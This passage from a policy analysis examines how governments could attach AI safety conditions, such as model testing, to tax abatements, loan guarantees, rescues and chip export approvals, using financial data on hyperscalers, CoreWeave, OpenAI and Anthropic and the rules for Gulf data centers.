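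The Oregon total does not show how much each company received. It also goes back to 2016, when data centers mostly ran ordinary websites and cloud services, so much of the money had nothing to do with frontier AI. But the program's annual cost grew by 762% over the decade, so recent years account for a large part of the total.

Only 11 states disclose which companies receive their tax breaks, according to Angelo, and the names can be misleading. A list of recipients in Louisiana might include Laidley but not Meta. STACK Infrastructure, Amazon's development partner in Louisiana, bought land through subsidiaries whose names did not reveal Amazon's involvement. Official lists may therefore understate how much support goes to large technology companies. Indiana's example may overstate how much goes to them nationally, because Amazon builds its own campuses in Indiana, while landlords have a bigger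 role in markets such as northern Virginia.

### How a flow-down clause would work

In Abilene, a flow-down clause would start in the tax abatement. The city would require Crusoe to put a safety condition in Oracle's lease, and Oracle would have to put the same condition in its contract with OpenAI. The city would also need a right to see evidence from OpenAI that it was complying. The contracts would have to require OpenAI to compensate Crusoe for any tax break it lost because OpenAI broke the condition. Otherwise Crusoe, the landlord, would bear the penalty even though it had no control over the model.

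A 2026 agreement between Haskell County, Texas, and another Crusoe company already includes some of the necessary terms. Crusoe can assign part of its tax abatement to a tenant that owns the servers, but the tenant has to become a party to the agreement and take on its share of the obligations. The county could then enforce those obligations against the tenant directly. If the site were structured like Abilene, however, these terms would cover Oracle but not OpenAI, because OpenAI would not own the servers.

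The agreement also includes conditions unrelated to data centers. Crusoe's company certifies that it will not boycott energy companies or discriminate against the firearms industry, as Texas law requires of many companies that contract with governments. A state can evidently use a local tax deal to impose conditions on how a company behaves elsewhere. But these conditions are easy for Crusoe to meet, and they do not require the county to evaluate anything technical.

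Haskell County's remedies would be weak against a developer that broke a safety condition. Under the agreement, the county can only cancel the abatement and recover the tax it waived, minus the payments the company has made, plus interest and legal costs. A developer would therefore save money by breaking any condition that cost more than this to meet. It could also release an untested model long before it lost any money, because it would have at least 60 days to fix a violation, and up to 150 in some cases, and the county could not cancel the abatement while a court was considering the dispute.

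How well a condition in a lease works also depends on the lease's length. Meta can leave Hyperion after four years, but the proposed tax deal lasts for 30, so a condition that depended on Meta's lease could end long before the tax break did. The parish could prevent this by requiring Laidley to impose the condition on every later tenant. Long leases make it harder to add a condition afterward, because the landlord has fewer opportunities to ask for one. Unless Hut 8's 15-year lease allows for changes, Anthropic could refuse a new safety clause until the early 2040s.

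When several companies share a site, the government also has to decide which of them to bind. A cloud company may have thousands of customers that train no large models, so a sensible clause would cover only customers that use more than a set amount of computing. If one company broke the condition, canceling the whole abatement would punish the others. Haskell County's agreement avoids this by treating each party's default separately, so a company loses only the tax break on its own property, and a developer that owns no property at the site would lose nothing.

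The most serious weakness is that developers can copy a model and run it somewhere else. If Louisiana required tests only for models trained at Hyperion, Meta could train its most capable model in another state and still use Hyperion to serve customers. If it required tests only for models running there, Meta could train a model at Hyperion and run it elsewhere. Even a rule covering both could miss a model that never used the site.

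To close these gaps, the condition would have to cover all of a developer's frontier models, wherever it trained or ran them. The developer would then weigh the cost to its whole business against the support for one campus, and it might decide that a $320 million tax exemption was not worth it. But a developer has to meet a company-wide condition only once. If ten campuses each received a $320 million exemption on the same condition, refusing it would put $3.2 billion at risk.

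## Which firms need public support

A $320 million tax exemption matters less to a company that can pay for a campus from profits than to one that has to borrow at 15%. Hyperscalers mostly spend cash from their other businesses. Neoclouds borrow, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power with money from customers and investors.

The table gives recent figures in billions of dollars. For the two developers, it shows revenue instead of operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in after running costs).

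| | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Debt and similar obligations | Other outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers and Oracle, January–September 2026 | 542.9 | 556.9 | Alphabet and Microsoft have sold 53.7 of notes and bonds since July | Alphabet sold 12.4 of new shares |
| CoreWeave, July–September 2026 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 46.9 of debt | 9 of customer prepayments expected within three months |
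| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | Revenue of 10, with continuing losses | Rents most of its computing | Nvidia guarantees up to 105 of its obligations | 11 raised from investors |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Revenue of 11.6 in the second quarter | 0.5 | 321.4 of leases that had not begun | Planned stock market listing |

### How far the hyperscalers' own cash goes

The four hyperscalers and Oracle brought in enough cash to cover 97% of their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they fell $14 billion short, after a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. They also paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and share buybacks, so they needed about $65 billion from cash reserves, borrowing and share sales. Stopping those payments would have cut that need by more than three-quarters, to $14 billion.

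Alphabet's operating cash flow covered only 82% of its capital spending in the third quarter. Part of that gap may be temporary. Rijo (2026) traces much of it to inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items, which absorbed $17.4 billion (*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Over the first nine months of the year, operating cash flow covered 96% of capital spending. The gap could widen again soon, because Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its annual plan.

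Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, also turned negative in the third quarter. It still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Microsoft brought in $58 billion and spent $39.4 billion, but then still sold $25 billion of bonds.

Public support is worth a little more to these companies when they borrow. An exemption that saves $400 million in sales tax on a $10 billion campus also lets a company borrow $400 million less. At 5% interest, that saves another $20 million a year. But the hyperscalers don't need government loans. Alphabet raised $41 billion from investors in three months, more than the $26.5 billion in the Energy Department's largest loan package ever.

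Investors could change this by selling shares in response to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13% in a day after its October results, erasing more than $500 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). If executives responded by dropping their least profitable projects, a saving of a few percent from public support might decide whether some projects went ahead. Support would then affect how much a hyperscaler builds, but the company would survive without it.

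### CoreWeave's debt

CoreWeave more than doubled its debt in the first nine months of 2026. Its balance sheets show debt of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $35.1 billion at the end of June (CoreWeave, 2026). Debt reached $46.9 billion by the end of September, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Interest cost $846 million in the third quarter, four times the company's operating income of $207 million, and CoreWeave lost $709 million overall.

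Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, puts the average interest rate on this debt at 7.9%. Cutting it by one percentage point would save:

$46.9 billion × 1% = $469 million a year

That is about $117 million a quarter, or a sixth of the third-quarter loss. Federal loans saved the Southern Company utilities about 1.1 percentage points in interest. The same discount on all of CoreWeave's debt would be worth roughly $520 million a year, but the company would still lose money. Its average interest rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for operating income to cover the interest, and that is presumably less than the US government itself pays.

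A lower rate could matter more for new borrowing. Yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds recently topped 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). The finance chief said the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at such yields. CoreWeave is instead planning a loan tied to customer contracts, and early talks point to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds pay.

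Suppose CoreWeave wanted to borrow $10 billion and a federal guarantee would let it do so at 5%:

| Source of the $10 billion | Interest rate | Interest per year | Saved by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured bonds | 14.5% | $1,450 million | $950 million |
| Loan tied to customer contracts | 7.25% | $725 million | $225 million |
| Loan with a federal guarantee | 5% | $500 million | |

The guarantee is worth $225 million a year to CoreWeave compared with its best alternative, the contract-backed loan, and $950 million a year compared with the bonds. As long as lenders offer that loan, CoreWeave would accept a condition costing up to $225 million a year and refuse one that cost more.

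Those contracts come from very few customers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean 2026) finds that CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 30% of third-quarter revenue and the next largest for 24%. A year earlier, a single customer had accounted for 67%. CoreWeave's filing identifies customers only by letters, and a letter can refer to a different company in each period. Without its largest customer, CoreWeave would have lost about $1.1 billion of revenue in the quarter, more than five times its operating income, and would still have owed interest on its debt.

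Customers are also becoming an important source of finance. During the quarter, CoreWeave's customers prepaid $2.1 billion more than the value of the prepaid computing it delivered. Without that extra cash, its operating cash flow would have been slightly negative. CoreWeave expects most of its capital in 2027 to come from customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia. A government offering cheap loans would have to compete with them.

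CoreWeave might gain more from getting power sooner than from lower interest rates. It has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but only about 1.7 gigawatts running. At its third-quarter revenue, each running gigawatt brings in about $9 billion a year. Connecting 0.2 gigawatts six months sooner would add around $900 million of revenue, though the company would have to pay for chips and electricity out of that. Cutting its interest rate by one percentage point would save about $235 million over the same six months.

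### Developers that rely on investors

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its losses also grew, and the company "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

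Investors are still funding OpenAI, but on less generous terms than it wanted. In its latest round, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

An $11 billion round is small next to OpenAI's computing plans. At the prices Nvidia expects to charge, it would buy equipment for about 0.3 gigawatts, while the Portsmouth campus is due to have 8. Nvidia expects to sell OpenAI $600 billion of equipment, about 12 times OpenAI's annualized revenue (current sales extended over a year), which was about $50 billion at the end of November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had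 not grown in two months and that quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below internal projections.

Anthropic has a better ratio, with revenue about twice its computing costs in the second quarter. But at the end of June it had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, equal to about seven years of revenue at that quarter's rate, and it may spend up to $567 billion on compute in all. It hopes to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Listing would let it raise money from many more investors, but only if they expect its revenue to keep growing.

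Both developers need credit more than tax relief, which mostly goes to their suppliers. A loan guarantee could determine whether anyone builds the campus they want to rent.

xAI depended on outside investors too until it became part of SpaceX. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and overtook revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet service. That figure includes rent from computing leases and sales from Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX bought, so it doesn't show that xAI's own models pay for themselves. But xAI now has a parent that can fund it from other businesses or by selling shares, which makes it more like the labs inside Google and Meta.

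### OpenAI's remarks about a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a government "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would repay lenders if the borrower could not. Lenders are wary of AI chips because no one knows how long they will stay valuable.

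Friar pointed out that a guarantee lowers the interest rate and also lets the borrower finance more of the purchase with debt. If lenders will cover 60% of a $10 billion chip purchase, the buyer has to find the other $4 billion. If a guarantee persuades them to cover 85%, the buyer needs only $1.5 billion, and $4 billion would be enough to buy almost $27 billion of chips. For a company with limited cash and large ambitions, the extra borrowing could be worth much more than the lower rate.

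The remark caused an outcry, and Friar wrote later that day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he said the company had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. He put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

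David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. He still wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

OpenAI had asked the White House science office for another kind of support nine days before Friar spoke. Its letter proposed widening the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a federal tax credit for chip factories, to cover AI data centers, server makers and grid equipment. Congress had just raised the credit to 35% for factories that open from 2026 onward. OpenAI also sought grants, loans and loan guarantees for grid equipment manufacturers.

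If the credit applied to the full cost of a $10 billion campus, it would be worth $3.5 billion, or about $2.8 billion after the owner lost the matching tax deductions. That is almost nine times the value of Virginia's exemption. An owner that owed no tax could take the credit as cash, so it would help loss-making neoclouds as well as hyperscalers. At Portsmouth, though, the landlord rather than OpenAI would claim the credit.

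Altman's denial covered only guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers, so it was consistent with the letter. But the request suggests that OpenAI thought public support on this scale would noticeably speed up construction. OpenAI also wanted support that companies would claim through the tax system, which would give officials less chance to negotiate over each project than a guarantee would.

The need Friar described persisted. In August 2026, Nvidia's guarantee for Portsmouth provided much of what she had wanted from the government, in return for the exclusive use of Nvidia equipment. OpenAI can refuse a government's terms if Nvidia or another supplier will do this again. Otherwise, a federal guarantee could be worth far more to it than state tax breaks.

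A company that could manage without a subsidy has less reason to accept the government's conditions than one that faces bankruptcy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the US government is already bailing the industry out. It cites tax breaks, investments in AI companies and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was not close to collapse, so these measures are subsidies.

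### How dependence changes with the market

The same guarantee can give a government very different amounts of leverage depending on what private lenders charge. Suppose a developer needs a ten-year, $10 billion loan to build a campus. At an interest rate of 7%, the campus is worth $1.5 billion to the developer after all other costs. Each extra percentage point of interest costs $100 million a year, which over ten years comes to about $670 million in today's money at an 8% discount rate. A federal guarantee would lower the interest rate to 6%.

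| Private interest rate | Value with the private loan | Value with the guarantee | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1,500 million | $2,170 million | $670 million |
| 9% | $160 million | $2,170 million | $2,010 million |
| 10% | Below zero, so the developer doesn't build | $2,170 million | $2,170 million |

When the private borrowing rate rises by two percentage points, the government's leverage triples even though its guarantee is unchanged. If the rate is above roughly 9.2%, the developer would abandon the campus without public support, so the government could ask for almost everything the project is worth.

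This assumes that only borrowing costs have changed. If lenders raise their rates because customers are buying less AI, the data center is also worth less. A developer that expects to leave it half empty won't want to build it even with a guarantee, so the government's leverage shrinks along with the project's value.

The fall 2026 sell-off seemed to be mostly about the cost of capital. CoreWeave lost more than 40% of its market value in a month, which Wheatley connects to fears that rising interest rates had made capital harder to get. Demand for its computing stayed strong. Management said prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and its contracted future revenue grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion. OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November is a reason for more caution about demand, but two months is too short to show that customers are losing interest.

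### Who would need rescue first

CoreWeave would probably run into trouble before any frontier developer did. It owes interest whether or not its customers pay, and it has no older, profitable business to draw on. The sell-off didn't cause such trouble. CoreWeave's shares rose more than 5% after its third-quarter results, and it was still negotiating with lenders. But if interest rates stayed high and a large customer left, it might be unable to refinance its loans as they came due.

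CoreWeave doesn't train frontier models, so a government that rescued it would have to use a flow-down clause, which would require CoreWeave to pass the government's conditions on to its customers. In 2025, CoreWeave announced contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and $14.2 billion with Meta. A company close to bankruptcy would be reluctant to impose new terms on customers like these, and it generally couldn't change a signed contract without their consent, so the government might have to offer the customers something too.

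The customers could also survive CoreWeave's bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a company can keep operating while a court holds off its creditors, so the servers would probably stay on. Customers could still lose some of their prepayments, and CoreWeave might try to get out of its less profitable contracts. Customers, lenders and Nvidia therefore all have a reason to keep the company in business, and they might step in before a government did.

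OpenAI would probably be the first frontier developer to need help. It loses money, has promised to rent computing for decades, and can't count on another business to pay the bill. If it couldn't raise new funding, it could build more slowly, sell shares at a lower price, turn to foreign state investors or seek a merger with a hyperscaler. Anthropic has similar commitments but covers its compute costs more easily. Google, Meta and xAI could use their parent companies' money, and each parent would probably cut its AI spending long before it asked for a rescue.

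Among the companies that train frontier models, Google and Meta receive tax breaks most directly and need public support least. OpenAI could need it much more, but current programs reach it mainly through other companies.

### Whether a crisis makes conditions stronger

A company that will fail without public money should accept almost any condition, because the alternative is bankruptcy. In March 2009, the Obama administration rejected General Motors' restructuring plan and made the chief executive's resignation a condition of further help. The company agreed because it could not get enough money elsewhere. On this view, a government that wants to impose safety conditions should have them ready for the next collapse in AI funding.

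A crisis can also leave the government with no acceptable alternative to supporting a firm. In October 2008, the US Treasury committed $125 billion to nine large banks and did not initially require them to report how they used it. Officials feared that failing banks would bring down the economy, so they could hardly threaten to withhold the money. If the government came to see a frontier AI developer as essential to national security, the developer could expect a rescue even if it refused the government's conditions.

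Let *R* be the public cost of a rescue, *F* the public cost of letting the company fail, and *B* the public benefit of a safety condition. The government can credibly refuse an unconditional rescue only if failure would cost less than the rescue, or *F* < *R*. It will want a rescue with the condition only if *F* > *R* − *B*. Both are true when:

*R* − *B* < *F* < *R*

For example, suppose a rescue costs $20 billion and the condition is worth $5 billion to the public. If failure would cost $10 billion, the government should let the company fail even if the company accepts the condition. If failure would cost $17 billion, the government can credibly insist on the condition. If failure would cost $50 billion, the company knows the government would rather rescue it without the condition than let it fail.

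Sacks's argument that other companies would replace a failed developer is therefore useful to a government that wants to attach conditions to its support. It implies that *F* is fairly low for any one developer, which makes a threat to refuse support believable. The government could lower *F* further by preparing to keep data centers running under new owners. The US government did something similar in 2009, when public money kept General Motors' factories open through its bankruptcy.

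A company might also accept an inexpensive condition even if it thought the government was probably bluffing. If *p* is the chance that the government would really let the company fail, and *X* is what its owners would lose, they should accept a condition that costs less than *p* × *X*. Suppose a crisis cut OpenAI's value by 90%, from $1.25 trillion to $125 billion, and investors saw a 5% chance that the government would carry out its threat. Refusing would cost them 5% of the remaining $125 billion on average, or about $6 billion. They would probably accept a model test that cost $100 million, but they might fight a rule that stopped the company from releasing its best model for a year.

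Fear that a developer will fail thus weakens a government most when its demands are expensive. Even a cheap condition would be hard to add at the last minute, because a rescue may have to close in days and officials would need to know beforehand which tests to require and who would run them. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to attach enforceable conditions to all federal investment in AI, which would settle some of these questions in advance. It also wants Congress to rule out bailouts. If companies believed that promise, they might take fewer risks with borrowed money, but the government would give up the chance to bargain with a developer that had run out of other options.

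## Whether developers could move their computing abroad

A developer that dislikes the terms of American support could also build in another country, but that is harder than moving to another state. A company can move its chips from Georgia to Texas without permission, but it needs the US government's permission to send them to Saudi Arabia. The government that sets conditions on a loan or land lease therefore also controls some of the company's alternatives.

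A developer that moved its computing abroad would avoid conditions attached to a particular place, such as federal land in Ohio, but not laws that cover the company wherever it operates. If OpenAI trained its models in Norway, it would still be an American company, and Congress could still require it to test them.

### When a foreign site reduces leverage

Consider again the $10 billion campus that is worth $1,000 million to a company without a state tax exemption and $1,320 million with it. If the company refuses the state's condition, it can build on the same site and pay the tax, or it can build abroad. Its best alternative is whichever is worth more:

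leverage = *V* − max(*A* at home, *A* abroad)

| Value of the best foreign site | What the company does if it refuses the condition | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | Stays and pays the tax | $320 million |
| $1,150 million | Builds abroad | $170 million |
| $1,400 million | Builds abroad, and would have done so anyway | None |

If the federal government blocked the export of the chips, the leverage would be $320 million in all three cases. That adds nothing in the first case, $150 million in the second and $320 million in the third. Export controls cannot raise the leverage above $320 million because that is the value of the exemption.

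The option of moving computing abroad matters more when a company can't escape a condition by turning down public support. If Congress prohibited American data centers from training any model whose developer had not agreed to safety tests, a developer could no longer avoid the tests by giving up tax breaks. Building abroad would become the main way to avoid them.

### The rules since January 2025

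The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports of AI chips need a license. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by shipping directly from Taiwan. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces the current controls to October 2022, when the bureau began limiting the computing power that Chinese companies could obtain.

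In its final week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, one of its aims was to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The largest American cloud companies could get a general authorization to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter of it in countries outside the group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. To put one gigawatt of AI computing in the United Arab Emirates under this authorization, a company would have needed more than 14 gigawatts worldwide.

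The Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

Replacing the Diffusion Rule took 18 months. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in late February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Until November, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, but the bureau enforced mainly earlier requirements. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes these as covering a list of restricted countries, plus companies anywhere that are headquartered in China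 or another country under a US arms embargo.

On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added two controls. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

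The second control covers data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies. Since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. Sellers now need a license if they know that a data center will supply such a company with more computing than about 760 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can provide.

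The November rule mainly restricts foreign companies, so it does little to stop an American developer from moving its computing abroad. It did not bring back the Diffusion Rule's limits on how much computing an American company can place there.

### Where a developer can take its chips

The bureau's restricted countries fall into three lists, based on national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. Some close partners appear on a restricted list but are exempt. For an American developer, the result is roughly this:

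| Group | Places | What the developer needs | Plans by American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Most of Europe, Japan, India | No license | Google: about 1 gigawatt in India |
| Open, with reporting | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license, but the seller reports the sale | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle: cloud data centers in Malaysia |
| Approval needed | United Arab Emirates | Nothing more for eight approved American companies; others must apply | OpenAI: 1 gigawatt |
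| Approval needed | Saudi Arabia | License | xAI: 500 megawatts |
| Closed | China, Russia | License, which it is unlikely to get for the best chips | None for training frontier models |

The open countries are the most obvious places to move, but many of them are short of electricity. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin in the early 2020s. Norway has plentiful hydropower, and in July 2025 OpenAI announced plans to use a 230-megawatt data center there, with perhaps another 290 megawatts to be added later. Even at full size, that would be less than 7% of the capacity OpenAI has leased at Portsmouth. Google has a larger plan for Visakhapatnam, India, where it said in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years.

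Moving to a site that takes longer to open would be expensive. By the earlier estimate, opening an 800-megawatt campus six months late could cost $5.2 billion. Developers can move the work of answering customers' requests more easily than training, because they can spread it across many smaller data centers, while training a frontier model works best with many chips close together.

The Gulf has more to offer a developer that wants one very large campus. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI. *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* names Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners and describes the cluster as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating that year.

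If G42 meets that date, the first phase will open about 19 months after the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. Frontier data centers in the United States take about as long to build. But 200 megawatts is only about a tenth of the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Abu Dhabi is also across the Gulf from Iran, and once a developer's servers are in another government's territory, the obsolescing bargain could work against the developer.

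In November 2025, xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-owned AI company. The bureau's July 2026 changes for the Emirates did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so chips going there still need licenses.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but this doesn't help an American developer that can't bring its best chips there. In January 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for selling Chinese customers certain chips that are less advanced than Nvidia's best. A seller can ship China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The sales also must not delay American orders, and the buyer has to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized users from renting the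 chips remotely.

### How a company gets approval in the Emirates

Sellers ordinarily need a license to send chips to a restricted country. They apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security and identify the buyer and the users, and other departments usually review the application too. In July 2026, the bureau's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) created a list of organizations that can receive chips in the Emirates without a license. The list includes the Emirati government, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

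Anthropic isn't on it. If Anthropic wanted to put its own servers in Abu Dhabi under the July rule, the process would go like this:

1. Anthropic identifies the company that will receive the chips and everyone who will use them. All of them have to be on the list, so approval for Anthropic alone would not be enough if an unlisted landlord took delivery.
2. Anthropic asks the bureau for an advisory opinion, which is a formal ruling on how the export regulations apply to it.
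3. The Secretary of Commerce consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and decides within 30 days whether to approve the company and for which products.
4. The bureau tells Anthropic the result within five days. If the answer is yes, it starts adding the company to the list, and the approval also covers Anthropic's subsidiaries.
5. Suppliers can then ship chips to Anthropic without a separate license for each sale. They still need one if, for example, they know that the chips will help train a model for the Chinese military.

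A government that wanted a safety condition would ask for it at the third step. The bureau has said it will judge requests for military and other sensitive goods case by case, based partly on the applicant's compliance record, but the July rule gives no separate criteria for AI chips. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* calls the details of the process "thin". That leaves officials room to ask Anthropic for model tests or stronger protection against theft.

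The government probably couldn't ask for much. Anthropic already rents most of its computing, and Amazon and Google could put chips in the Emirates without a license and rent them to Anthropic. The government has already given up its best opportunity to seek concessions from the eight American companies on the list. Their approvals don't expire, so the bureau would have to change the rule before asking them for anything new.

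### How access to chips changed G42

The Emirati companies got a much less generous deal. Before 2024, G42 used equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei, and American officials worried that advanced technology could reach China through G42. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The Next Web reports that G42 removed its Huawei equipment for the deal. G42 also agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board.

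Washington has asked for more since then:

| When | What G42 did or accepted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Removed Huawei equipment | Microsoft's investment and partnership |
| November 2025 | Accepted security and reporting requirements | Permission to buy chips equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s |
| February 2026 | Built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers | In July, chips without a license until April 6, 2027 |
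| Under discussion | Selling a majority stake to American companies | Possibly, chips after April 2027 |

The November 2025 permission, which Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* describes, covered few chips for a campus of this size. At roughly 2 kilowatts for each processor and its cooling, 35,000 processors need about 70 megawatts, or about 140 megawatts if the government was counting units that hold two processors each. Either way, the chips would use less than 3% of the campus's five gigawatts. By approving chips in small batches, the government could see whether G42 met its terms before allowing more.

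American officials have also continued to link chip access explicitly to security. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department promised the Emirates continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department praised G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the secure system in which the company runs American chips.

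The case is good evidence that a government can change a company's behavior by controlling something the company can't easily replace. G42 needs more chips every year, and Huawei's were less capable and harder to get. An inspector can see whether a data center contains Huawei equipment, which makes that condition much easier to enforce than a promise to test a model properly. It is less clear how much of the change in 2024 was due to chips, because Microsoft also offered money and a partnership.

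The case is weaker evidence of leverage over frontier developers. G42 made the concessions, while OpenAI, which will use the computing, got its own approval with no expiration date. The publicly known terms concern China and chip security, and none requires OpenAI to test a model before releasing it.

### Whether export controls make conditions harder to escape

A government could use its power over exports to support conditions it sets at home. If a developer threatened to move to Malaysia to avoid a safety test, the government could narrow the exemption for American companies there. The November rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the license requirement after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The developer would have trouble finding other chips, because American companies design nearly all the best AI chips, including the ones Google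 and Amazon use in place of Nvidia's.

Control over chips could give the government more leverage than most kinds of support. Suppose OpenAI could receive chips in Abu Dhabi only if it submitted its models for testing, and its next best site would open six months later. At the earlier estimate of about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, the government would have up to $6.5 billion of leverage over a one-gigawatt cluster.

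That figure falls to zero if an open country has an equally good site that would be ready just as soon. To prevent this, the government would have to require licenses for chip exports to allies too, as the Diffusion Rule did. Industry, partners and allies protested against that rule before the administration abandoned it, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States also relies on some of these countries to make its chips and the machines that produce them, so it would have a lot to lose from a dispute with them. For now, the shortage of large sites with enough power probably does more than the chip rules to keep developers from moving to allied countries.

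The government also can't recall chips that are already abroad. A developer with a full data center in India could keep using it for years, even if the government stopped all new shipments. The threat of a cutoff would grow stronger as the chips needed replacing.

The November rule covers some chips even after they have been exported. If a data center's owner starts renting a large amount of computing to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, the owner now needs a license. Data centers that were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". A similar rule could require a license for training a frontier model abroad without safety tests. But the penalty works best against companies that want more chips. Morrison Foerster also describes some of the bureau's claims about existing data centers as contestable, so a court might not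 accept a broader rule.

The biggest weakness in the government's leverage may be that it wants to export. When the Bureau of Industry and Security released the November rule, it said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, which makes refusing it chips more expensive. G42 has said that it and its partners will match in the United States what they build in the Emirates, so officials can approve a foreign campus without feeling that they are losing an American one.

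A government with these priorities can still use export controls forcefully, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two released models. But developers will give little weight to a threat to block their foreign data centers while the same officials are exempting them from licenses.

Washington's next opportunity in the Gulf comes on April 6, 2027, when G42's permission to receive chips without a license expires. To influence OpenAI, Washington could renew the permission only for data centers whose tenants agree to have their models tested. OpenAI might respond by having the chips delivered to itself or Oracle, since both companies are on the approved list. That would work only if G42 no longer counted as a recipient or user of the chips, which would be difficult to arrange while G42 builds the cluster and hosts it on its own campus.

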